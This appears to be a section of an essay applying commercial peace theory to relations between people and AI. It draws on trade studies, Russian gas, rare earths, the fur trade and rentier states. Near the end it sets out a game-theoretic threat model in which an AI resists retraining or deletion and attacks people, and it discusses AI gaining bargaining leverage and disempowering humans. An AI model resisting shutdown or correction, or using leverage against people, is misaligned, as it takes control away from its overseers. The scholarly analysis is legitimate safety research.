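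This is stronger evidence than the older regressions offer, because a sea route's length does not depend on how well two governments get along. It still relies on the assumption that aircraft affected conflict only through trade. Soderlund found that trade also grew in goods that rarely travel by air, so cheaper air freight cannot fully explain the growth. Shorter flights probably made it easier for people to meet. If tourists, students and business travellers also make governments less hostile, the 30 percent figure overstates the effect of trade. The estimate also rests mainly on pairs of countries with roundabout sea routes, whereas most disputes are between close neighbours.

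### Towns and voters

National totals do not show how the prospect of lost trade affects a political decision, which Schneider considers a main weakness of the field. Two studies of communities inside countries come closer to showing this. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), the political economist Saumitra Jha compared South Asian towns that had been medieval trading ports with towns that had not. Muslim traders in the ports had access to Indian Ocean shipping networks that Hindus could neither copy nor seize, so both communities gained from exchange. Between 1850 and 1950, the former ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots, even though their populations were more mixed.

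Europeans had broken Muslim dominance of overseas trade two centuries earlier. Jha credits the lasting peace to local institutions that developed to support the exchange and outlived it. The difference later shrank, but between 1950 and 1995 the old ports were still half as prone to riots. Peace survived the loss of the original trade, though Hindus and Muslims still lived side by side and had other dealings with each other.

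Jha and the economist Moses Shayo then ran a randomised trial, which rules out reverse causation because chance decides who trades. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), they gave likely voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets before Israel's 2015 election and paid them to trade actively for up to seven weeks. Participants became more likely to vote for parties that favoured the peace process, less opposed to concessions, and more aware of the economic risks of conflict. The trial measured votes, so it could not show whether fewer people would fight.

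### States that still needed each other

On average, the record supports Montesquieu's claim about nations. When two states trade more with each other, they are somewhat less likely to fight, and the air-route evidence indicates that trade is probably part of the cause. The size of the effect is much less certain. Doubling trade cuts the risk of conflict by almost a third on one estimate and by a tenth or less on another, and Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny find no effect.

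All of these estimates come from states that still needed one another. Trade between countries often doubles or halves, but no country in the data stopped needing anything foreigners make while also becoming far stronger than all of them. At Feng and colleagues' rate, halving trade would raise the risk by about 43 percent, but nobody knows whether that rate would hold as trade approached zero. Oneal and Russett found signs in *The Kantian Peace* that the benefits of trade rise quickly at first and then level off, which would mean that the last part of the trade to disappear matters most.

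One-sided dependence is closer to the case of AI, and the evidence on it conflicts. Russett and Oneal found no sign that unequal trade increases conflict, while Barbieri found extreme dependence dangerous whether or not it was equal. *Interdependence*, a chapter of teaching notes on Blattman's book, includes a simple test with data from 1870 to 2010, in which the more dependent side started fewer disputes and the less dependent side started more. The test is not rigorous, according to the notes. The model by Martin and colleagues offers little help because they derive its formula for two countries of equal size.

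*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) uses tariffs on China to study what happens when a country deliberately reduces its dependence on a trading partner. The country needs to concede less to keep the peace, but the risk of escalation can rise because both sides have less reason for restraint. If an AI learned to do without human suppliers, finding another customer would not restore the balance unless that customer could also protect people.

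The Correlates of War dispute records cover only conflicts between recognised states, so they leave out the closest historical parallels, colonial wars in which a much stronger power could take land from people it had once traded with.

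## Russian gas, rare earths and one-sided dependence

A state can turn another state's dependence on it into power without fighting. The economist Albert Hirschman, a refugee from Nazi Germany, explained how in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Hardly anyone noticed the book at the time, according to Barry Eichengreen (2026), but it now has a large following among people who study how governments use trade as a weapon.

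### How trade gives one side influence

Hirschman pointed out that the gains from trade give each side a way to threaten the other as well as a reason to keep the peace. If Bulgaria depends on exports to Germany, the German government can ask for favours in return for continuing the trade. He called this the influence effect, and it is strongest when stopping the trade would hurt the partner far more than the state that stops it. His supply effect is the more familiar way trade adds to a state's power, by bringing in goods its army needs.

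On this reasoning, a government that wants influence should trade with small countries, because the same volume of trade is a much larger share of their economies than of its own. It should pay well for goods they would struggle to sell elsewhere, so that their farmers and exporters come to rely on the trade and defend it at home. Germany did much of this in southeastern Europe in the 1930s. It often paid above world prices for crops, but in credits that the sellers could spend only on German goods. By 1938 Germany took 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 percent of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's trade.

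The pattern predated the Nazi government. In 1925, Hirschman's index of how far a country concentrates its trade on small partners was 158 for German exports, compared with 114 for British and 93 for French exports. Stephen Gross's *Export Empire* describes how German businessmen and academics used trade fairs, chambers of commerce and educational exchanges to make Germany the Balkan states' largest trading partner between the wars.

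Historians disagree about what Germany gained. Ritschl (2003), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, examined Germany's secret foreign exchange balances for 1938 to 1940 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. That weakens the claim that Germany exploited its neighbours through trade, though a state buying influence may be willing to overpay. The influence Germany gained through trade was also limited. In March 1941 Yugoslav officers overthrew their government two days after it joined Germany's alliance, and Germany invaded within a fortnight despite the trade between the two countries.

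### Being hurt and being unable to adapt

Hirschman knew that influence depends on how easily the weaker side can find other partners. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye developed this into a distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a cut-off hurts a country before it changes its policies, and vulnerability is how much it still hurts after the country has done what it can to adapt. In their example, two countries each import 35 percent of their oil, so a price rise hurts both equally at first. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is more vulnerable. Keohane and Nye thought vulnerability mattered more for power, because a threat to cut off supply is weaker when the other side can adapt.

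The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, added that power can come from a country's position in a network as well as from its balance of trade with another country. Networks of finance and information tend to grow unevenly, so that most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor the traffic or use what Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, which means shutting others out. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Iran could not respond by turning to friendlier trading partners, because their banks used SWIFT too. Daniel Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage over everyone else in the network.

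### Russian gas

Europe's dependence on Russian gas turned out to be mostly sensitivity, though it had looked like vulnerability. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the gas the European Union imported. From the second half of that year Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, met its long-term contracts but sold little beyond them, and it let the storage sites it controlled in Europe run low before winter. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and in April Gazprom stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused to pay in roubles. It cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 percent of capacity in June, 20 percent in July and zero by early September. Explosions wrecked the pipeline later that month.

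The European benchmark gas price rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to more than €300 in August 2022. By the end of that year it was below €80. European companies had bought liquefied natural gas (LNG), which travels by ship, from the United States and other sellers, and Norway had pumped more gas through its pipelines. Households and factories had also used less, and EU gas consumption fell by about 13 percent in 2022. Germany opened its first LNG terminal in December, ten months after the invasion. Europe got through the winter without rationing gas or dropping its support for Ukraine.

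Russia's leverage lasted about a year and a half after it first restricted supplies, and was strongest for a single summer. It ended because other countries could also sell gas, and because Gazprom had carried out its threat and had little left to withhold. The cut-off also hurt Russia, since the pipelines from its western gas fields ran to Europe and could not be redirected. In 2023 Gazprom made its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

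Europe still depends on Russia for some of its gas. Russia's share of EU gas imports is now 12 percent, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament in October, as reported in h.ua's *ЄС повністю відмовиться від російського газу до кінця 2027 року* (2026). In the first eight months of 2026 Europe spent €7.3 billion on Russian Arctic gas, more than in the whole of 2025. The total has since reached €10.2 billion, according to Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026). Europe's substitutes had become expensive, with gas prices rising by 140 percent after the war in Iran began in late February.

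European buyers have gone back to Russian gas because it is convenient, but their governments intend to end what is left of the trade and accept higher costs to do so. A ban on Russian LNG takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *EU Russian Gas Phase-Out 2027 Explained* (Caldero, 2026) gives late 2027 as the final deadline for all Russian gas.

### Rare earths against chips

China's hold on rare earths has lasted longer. Rare earths are seventeen metals used in strong magnets, engines, missiles and electronics. The International Energy Agency estimates that China does 60 percent of the world's rare earth mining and 90 percent of the refining, according to The Wire China. Refining is the chokepoint because ore mined elsewhere is often sent to China to be refined.

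In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has tightened the rules several times since. In *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, Joris Teer (2026) lists Chinese export controls on gallium, rare earths and at least seven other materials between 2023 and 2026, most of them imposed after new American tariffs or technology restrictions. In December 2024 China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

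On 4 April 2025, China began to require licences to export heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan were warning of halted production (CSIS, *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*), and Washington negotiated a 90-day truce. On 9 October, China announced much wider controls. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to ship goods between third countries if the goods contained even traces of Chinese rare earths. The rule uses a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's sense, and it resembles the rules the United States uses to control foreign-made chips.

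Three weeks later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year pause. China suspended the October controls, and the United States suspended its "50% ownership rule", an extension of its trade blacklist (China Economic Review, *China-US agree rare earth truce, halt some other trade restrictions*). The Wire China (2025) concluded that the mineral curbs had forced Washington to put off a major expansion of its export controls.

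American supplies did not return to normal during the pause, because China kept the April licensing requirements in force. Its exports to the United States of yttrium, which protects jet engines from heat, fell from 333 tons in the eight months before the controls to 17 tons in the eight months after. The price of gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its price at the start of 2025, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. Global Trade Alert found that China's total magnet exports in the six months after Busan were the highest for those months in five years, while its magnet exports to the United States were the lowest. Teer is more pessimistic about supplies to other countries, but agrees that the squeeze on the United States continued.

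The truce still holds, though under some strain. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause on the October controls by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Ten days later, while Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule on AI chips took effect. The wider truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). American rare-earth imports remain nearly 75 percent below their level before the restrictions, according to a CSIS estimate in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026).

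China has had this leverage for more than three years and still has it. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, was too optimistic about the timing when it argued, around the time of the truce, that China's leverage was at its peak and already declining because American and allied plants would start up during the one-year pause. In 2025 the United States mined and processed about a third of the rare earths it used, and 71 percent of its imports came from China. Washington has since committed more than $7.3 billion to new mines and factories and guaranteed some producers a minimum price, but CSIS expects the work to take years. Japan began investing in other sources after a Chinese cut-off in 2010, but China was still able to use rare earths against it in 2026.

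Gas was easier to replace than rare earths because many countries already produced it for export and high prices drew the cargoes to Europe. Rare-earth refining is a small, technically difficult business, and Chinese overproduction has kept prices too low for most rivals to survive. China also restricts the export of its refining technology and the movement of its specialists. In June 2026 it put ten American firms on its export-control list, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the companies meant to supply the substitutes (Shanghai Metals Market, *China Hits Back*). China loses very little by withholding a few hundred tons of yttrium, whereas Gazprom gave up its main market.

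The United States and China each hold something the other cannot yet replace, and both have backed away from a full cut-off, which counts in favour of commercial peace theory. But both governments are spending heavily to end the dependence that restrains them. According to CSIS, the benefits of ending American dependence include a stronger position in a crisis over Taiwan and the freedom to use tariffs and chip controls without fear of retaliation.

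### Dividing the gains with an AI

Suppose people and AI systems can produce 100 units by working together. Alone, AI could get 10 and people could get 40. These outside options add up to 50, so a deal creates a surplus of 50. If the two sides split the surplus equally, each gets 25 more than it could alone, so AI gets 35 and people get 65.

If AI can get *a* on its own and people can get *h* on their own, AI receives (100 + *a* − *h*)/2 and people receive (100 + *h* − *a*)/2. Each unit added to AI's outside option moves half a unit from people to AI, even if AI never uses that option.

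| AI alone | People alone | Surplus from a deal | AI receives | People receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| 55 | 40 | 5 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Above 60 | 40 | None | No deal | No deal |
| 55 | 5 | 40 | 75 | 25 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 92.5 | 7.5 |

In the first three rows, the two sides cooperate fully and produce 100 units each time. The volume of trade stays the same, but people lose more than a third of their income as their leverage shrinks. Once AI can get more than 60 units alone, no division of the 100 satisfies both sides, and trade stops.

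The fifth row leaves AI as it was in the third but supposes that people have come to rely on it and let their own skills, firms and institutions run down. They could get only 5 units without AI, and their share falls from 42.5 to 25. People are also now the more dependent side. In the first row, a breakdown would make AI lose 25 of its 35 units, about 70 percent, and people lose 25 of their 65, under 40 percent. In the fifth, AI would lose 20 of its 75 units, about a quarter, and people would lose 20 of their 25. Bulgaria was in a similar position with Germany, though Bulgaria had never been the stronger side.

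Human reliance on AI also makes the trade last longer. If people can get only 5 units alone, a deal remains possible until AI can get 95 alone, rather than 60. The last row shows a stable, peaceful arrangement in which people keep 7.5 units out of 100. Losing the ability to manage without AI would delay the breakdown of commercial peace but leave people much poorer while the peace lasted.

These figures depend on the rule for dividing the surplus. A tougher bargainer could take more than half of it. The economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued in 1989 that an outside option should matter only if it beats what a party would get anyway. Under their rule, the first two rows split 50–50 because neither side would do better by leaving. When AI could get 55 alone, it gets 55. People lose nothing until AI can get more than half of the total alone, and then they lose one unit for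 every unit AI gains. This rule fits a party that has to abandon the talks for good to use its alternative. Splitting the surplus equally fits better when each side can live on its own production while the talks drag on, as people could if they stopped work with AI for a few months. Under both rules, AI's share rises while trade continues. The calculation also works if an obedient AI's owners bargain for it and collect its share.

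Keohane and Nye's distinction adds time to the analysis. People who could get only 5 units in the first month without AI might get back to 40 after several years of relearning, as Europe recovered from the loss of Russian gas. A threat to withdraw AI would still work on them if they could not get through those years.

### What people hold now

For now, people are in the first row because they control what AI systems need to run. Chips are the tightest chokepoint. Nvidia and a few other firms design the leading ones, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A newcomer would need many years to copy this capacity, as with rare-earth refining, and it is uncertain how soon AI could run such a supply chain itself. Even so, Chinese companies have found loopholes in the American chip rules, and the Trump administration has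 been trying to close them since November.

Electricity is more like gas, because many companies in many countries sell it and a data centre can generate its own. A local authority can therefore delay a project more easily than it can cut off AI's power everywhere. Customers and investors can withdraw their money quickly, but the pressure falls on the companies that own the AI. Legal permission is the broadest of the four, since governments decide who may build a data centre, buy a chip or release a model. But it works only while courts and police can enforce it, and enforcing it against an uncooperative AI would mean cutting off its chips and power.

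These inputs belong to competing companies and governments rather than to a single body acting for humanity, and each owner would profit by selling while the others refused. Russia lost its leverage over Europe in much the same way, because Norway and the United States were willing to supply the gas that Gazprom withheld.

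## The fur trade and oil states

Gazprom lost its leverage when Europe found other sellers of gas. Native American hunters around Hudson Bay were in a better position for much of the eighteenth century, because British and French traders competed to buy their furs. But a buyer can also stop wanting what the seller has. In North America, settlers came to want land more than furs. In oil states, governments came to rely on oil money and had little need to tax their citizens' work.

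### What each side supplied

A regular fur trade began in the late sixteenth century, when beaver hats came into fashion in Europe. According to the economic historians Carlos and Lewis, Native Americans trapped the animals and carried the pelts to the trading posts. They also wore some pelts as clothing for a year or more, which removed the stiff outer hairs and made the soft wool easier to turn into felt, so hatters usually paid extra for them. In the 1720s hatters learned to get the same effect by brushing new skins with a mercury solution, and worn skins soon became cheaper than new ones.

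In return, Europeans supplied metal tools, weapons and cloth. In 1740, guns, ammunition, knives and other equipment made up 44 percent of the value of the goods that Native traders received at York Factory, the largest post of the British Hudson's Bay Company. Alcohol and tobacco made up 24 percent, cloth and other luxuries 23 percent, and household goods such as kettles and blankets 9 percent. Native Americans still spent at least three-quarters of their working time hunting, gathering and preparing food, and they also helped feed the posts.

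When the French trader La Vérendrye moved into the region in the 1730s, the Hudson's Bay Company had to compete for furs and raised the prices it paid hunters. The hunters trapped more in response, and they had little reason to spare a beaver that someone else might take. The number of beaver skins York Factory received fell from about 34,300 a year in the early 1740s to 15,500 a year in the 1760s. Fort Albany, further south, received only 3,600 in 1770. In the nineteenth century silk replaced beaver in fashionable men's hats, and the hunters, who had already lost much of their beaver stock, lost much of their market too.

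### From furs to land

Farmers had less use for Native Americans than fur traders did. The French lived mainly by the fur trade and needed Native Americans as skilled trappers, while British colonists cleared forests for crops and drove away the game that Native Americans lived on. In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, the legal scholar Kades thinks this may explain why the French had more peaceful relations with Native Americans.

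Military strength mattered too. The historian Richard White, whom Kades quotes, describes a "middle ground" around the Great Lakes, where Europeans and Native Americans accommodated each other because neither side could get its way by force. This arrangement ended when the Americans became strong enough to dictate terms. White's explanation emphasizes power more than economic need, but the two causes are hard to separate because settlers grew stronger while the fur trade shrank.

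Governments knew that trade could help keep the peace. Massachusetts subsidised trade with Native Americans long after it stopped being profitable, because wars cost much more. President Jefferson defended loss-making federal trading houses in 1802 for similar reasons. Kades adds that some tribes had forgotten how to make bows or pottery, and that tribes dependent on settlers for such necessities were much less likely to resist pressure to give up land.

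*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) reaches a similar result with a formal model. Settlers first choose how much violence or pressure to use, the Native people choose how much to resist, and the settlers then offer a price for the land. If the Native people reject it, war follows. The more they value the settlers' goods, the less it costs the settlers to make an acceptable offer, so war becomes less likely. But settlers also use violence before the bargaining to bring the price down. In this model, one-sided dependence makes outright seizure less likely but does not make the deal fair.

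### Raid or trade?

The economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, explained the change from buying land to fighting for it by comparing the costs of each. Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, applies their model to wars between tribes. According to Benson, a deal becomes less likely when fighting gets cheaper for either side, negotiating gets more expensive, or the land becomes more valuable to the side that would seize it.

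An example with invented numbers separates the effects of trade and cheaper fighting. Suppose settlers are certain to win a war over a piece of land. The war would cost each side 6 units, while negotiating a sale would cost each side 4. The two sides also trade furs, which is worth 5 units to each and would end if they fought. Buying instead of fighting would save the settlers 6 + 5 − 4 = 7 units before the price, so they will pay up to 7 for the land, however much it is worth to them. The table shows what happens if the fur trade ends, if an army cuts the settlers' cost of war to 1, or both.

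| Fur trade | Cost of war to settlers | Most the settlers would pay | Joint saving from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Ends | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Continues | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Ends | 1 | Nothing | None |

Either change alone lowers the price but leaves room for a deal. When both happen, no deal is possible, because the settlers would negotiate only if the tribe paid them 3 units, and the tribe would save only 2 by avoiding war. The loss of trade and the falling cost of war can therefore together lead to war, even if historians treat them as rival explanations.

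The example also helps explain why land was so cheap. The United States usually paid less than two cents an acre east of the Mississippi and sold the land to settlers for about two dollars. If the price depends on what the buyer saves by not fighting, a stronger buyer pays less. Wood (1992) concluded in *The elasticity of force*, a thesis supervised by Anderson, that the government did use its military strength to lower prices. The law lowered them further, because the Supreme Court confirmed in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) that only the federal government could buy Native land, so a tribe could not look for a better offer.

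### Why the battles came when they did

Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, according to the summary of Anderson and McChesney's counts in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles soared while treaties ceased. Anderson and McChesney stress the standing army created during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Afterwards they could lobby Washington to take it for them, and taxpayers elsewhere shared the cost. Officers also needed wars to win promotion.

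Bargaining also became more difficult. Eastern tribes farmed land with boundaries their neighbours respected, while many Plains peoples followed the bison, which made it harder to settle who could sell which land (The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*).

The falling cost of fighting fits the timing of the shift from treaties to battles better than the decline of the fur trade does. Beaver had become scarce in the east long before 1840, yet the government kept signing many more treaties than it fought battles. The evidence is less clear in the west, where the Rocky Mountain fur trade peaked between 1820 and 1840, according to History Colorado's *A Brief History of the Fur Trade*. Its decline there coincided with the growth of the army. An 1851 treaty had given Americans a right of way across the Plains, but demand for land also jumped when about 100,000 gold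 seekers headed for Colorado after 1858 (CCCOnline's *The Indian Wars*).

Canada provides a rough comparison. Its fur trade also declined, and its government signed treaties with many northern tribes after 1867, but there was much less fighting than in the United States. Canada had a small army and few settlers on the Plains. The peace was still brutal, and James Daschuk's *Clearing the Plains* (2013) describes officials withholding food from starving people to force them onto reserves.

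The counts of treaties and battles also make the earlier period look more voluntary than it was. American negotiators used bribes, fraud and threats, so Kades calls the choice between raid and trade a "false dichotomy". He describes a cycle in which the government bought land on the frontier and settlers moved in, bringing disease and thinning out the game. The land beyond then became less valuable to its owners, who sold it cheaply in turn. The stronger side could worsen the other's outside option without fighting. Treaties also stopped partly because Congress ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871.

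A group that has little need for a people's work may still want what they own. Fur traders needed Native Americans as partners, but farmers and miners wanted their land. The traders' interest in peace mattered less as farmers and miners came to outnumber them. Similarly, AI companies that profit from human customers might want peace while other companies or AI systems want the land and energy that people use.

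The comparison also has limits. Much of the damage to New England's tribes came from disease rather than trade. Their population fell from about 70,000 in 1600 to fewer than 12,000 by 1675. Native Americans also never controlled the supply of European ships, guns or settlers, whereas people still control the chips and electricity that AI needs.

### Governments that live on oil

A government can also stop needing its own citizens. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that relies largely on income such as oil revenue. A government that depends on taxes has to keep taxpayers productive and reasonably willing to pay, and taxpayers can ask for a say in return. A government with oil money can spend it on the army, the elite and the public, and has less reason to bargain with its citizens.

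The political scientist Michael Ross tested this idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and this also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil governments tax little and spend freely, which reduces demands for political change. They can also afford stronger security forces. And oil makes a country richer without moving many people into the industrial and service jobs that often strengthen demands for democracy.

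Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing different countries can mislead, because an oil state might have been authoritarian even without oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and some of their results linked greater reliance to more democracy.

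Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments in many developing countries seized control of their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change, oil again appeared to make transitions to democracy less likely. Dividing the data after seeing the first result is somewhat suspect, but there is a good independent reason to do it, because oil can free a government from relying on taxpayers only if the government receives the money. On balance, the evidence suggests that oil helps existing autocracies survive, but it is much less informative about whether oil destroys established democracies.

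Losing bargaining power need not mean poverty. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) states that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Several Gulf states charge their citizens no personal income tax, provide free schooling and health care, and employ a large share of working citizens in government jobs. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave each citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free basic food, and Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending.

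The timing suggests that fear of unrest partly motivated this generosity. When protests threatened the monarchy in neighbouring Bahrain that March, Saudi Arabia sent troops to support it. Gulf rulers need little tax from their citizens, but they still need citizens to stay calm and to serve in the police and army.

The Gulf states also depend heavily on workers who have almost no influence. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who build the cities and staff the hospitals and hotels. Employers can usually replace one of these workers with another from abroad. Being useful gives people power only if they are hard to replace and can act together.

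### The same argument about AI

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could affect most countries as oil has affected rentier states. Governments and firms invest in people because they need workers. Schools and hospitals produce workers who pay taxes, and good wages attract skilled staff. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, that reason to invest would disappear. Drago and Laine expect firms to replace junior staff first and then more senior staff. Unlike oil, AI could replace workers in almost every industry.

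In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and labour earns about 60 percent of GDP. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance may protect people more than voting does, and that it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

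On this account, people could lose influence without an AI rebellion or sudden seizure of power. A firm that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a state that did so might fall behind other states. People as a whole could lose control even if each AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but no longer steer events, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food. Gulf citizens are closer to relative disempowerment, though their rulers are still human and live among them.

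Both arguments apply commercial peace theory within a country. They predict that governments and firms will treat people worse as they have less to lose by doing so.

### Elections, ownership and law

Voters can have influence without working. Governments in rich democracies no longer need pensioners' labour but still make large payments to them, largely because pensioners vote in great numbers. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the late 1960s, and it remains one. It invests much of its oil revenue in a national fund. Drago and Laine treat Norway as evidence that strong institutions can prevent the curse.

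Pensioners, however, depend on the taxes of people who still work, and most Norwegians also work and pay tax, so neither example shows what happens when a government needs almost nobody's labour. Kuwait is a less reassuring example, because its elected parliament was unusually powerful for the Gulf, but the emir dissolved it in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue in an AI-run state but to matter less, because politicians would rely on AI advice and a government could take back rights with little to lose.

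People might instead keep their influence by owning AI companies through shares, pension funds or a public fund like Norway's. Ownership would replace lost wages, and shareholders can vote out directors. But shares are very unequally distributed, and an owner's claim has value only if courts and police enforce it. Tribes, for example, held treaties guaranteeing their land, but in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break those treaties on its own authority. The government still kept paying for land in almost every case, so legal habits restrained it somewhat even after the tribes had lost the power to resist.

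Most Native Americans were not yet United States citizens when the court decided *Lone Wolf*, and they could not vote out the politicians who broke the treaties. Today's citizens are better protected because they can vote and because the judges, officials and soldiers who enforce their laws come from the public and can refuse to carry out an abusive order. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about losing this second protection. If AI systems take over policing and military work, a government would need fewer people to go along with its orders, and it would have less reason to fear the kind of unrest that led Gulf rulers to spend more in 2011.

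Governments could tax AI and share out the money. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a charge on the use of AI models collected when consumers buy AI services, which would replace some of the tax revenue lost from wages. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could make people depend on the state just when the state stopped depending on them. A tax on consumer purchases would at least give a government some reason to want consumers to have money to spend, while a tax on the profits of firms that sell mainly to other firms would not.

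The two AI arguments describe incentives, which do not fully determine what governments will do. Rulers also act from conviction, habit, rivalry and fear of disgrace, and oil has not made every government neglect its people. Even so, people have good reason to secure their votes, property and legal rights while governments and firms still need their work, since Norway's voters had that power before the oil money arrived and most Gulf citizens did not.

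## Contract rights for AI systems

In most of the cases discussed so far, legal rights protected people from someone stronger. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue that people would be safer if AI systems had some of the same rights. Their article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, is the fullest application of commercial peace theory to AI. They would let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI with goals of its own would then have a reason to trade with people instead of fighting them.

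### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, which lets a company retrain or delete its AI systems at will. The company has good reason to do so if a system's goals differ even partly from its own, because a system that shares 40 percent of its goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 percent. The system has reason to resist, since retraining or deletion would stop it from pursuing its current goals. If it does, the police and other officials will side with the company. The company therefore gets the benefit of shutting the system down, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone the AI expects to take the company's side.

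In their first game, people and an AI can each attack the other or ignore it. Attacking means trying to disable the other side for good, which for people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. A limited attack would make little sense, because the victim could regroup and strike back.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

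If the AI expects people to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If it expects people to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

The result depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values, and it requires that a lone attacker does better than it would at peace. If attacking were damaging enough to leave the attacker with less than 3,000, mutual restraint could last without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

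### Why a ban on shutdown falls short

An obvious remedy is to forbid companies from deleting or retraining AI systems. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this rule, people respect the ban but still make the AI work almost entirely for them. The AI obeys because its payoff is 1,500, compared with 1,000 if it rebelled, while people get 3,500.

This arrangement breaks down easily. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone. The 5,000 that a lone attacker gets is enough to cover both, but if it were only 3,999, no division would be enough, and the two sides would go back to attacking each other. People could also get more work out of the AI by breaking the ban and threatening it, so the AI has reason to doubt that the ban will last.

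### What contracts change

Both sides gain from a contract, so each has its own reason to keep the contract system going. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each have 1 unit if they do not trade and 3 if they do. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. The seller can cheat in the same way, so neither risks a deal. If courts can make a cheater pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep their word.

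The contract rights that Salib and Goldstein have in mind are for ordinary deals. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because if one side broke it there might be no court left to hear the case. But an AI might, for instance, invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Property rights would let it keep what it earned, and the right to sue for damage would stop people from forcing bad terms on it by threatening to destroy it.

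These rights would also allow punishment in proportion to what an AI had done. Under present law, a misaligned AI already expects to be deleted, so the threat of a penalty adds no deterrent. Goldstein told HKU Bulletin, in *Does AI Have a Mind?*, that property and contract rights give AI systems "skin in the game", because a court could take some of an AI's property without shutting it down.

A single deal is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack can happen only once, and deals can continue indefinitely. After 1,667 rounds each side has earned 5,001, so both do better by trading. As evidence, Salib and Goldstein cite some of the same studies of states, Indian port towns and Israeli voters that support commercial peace theory in general.

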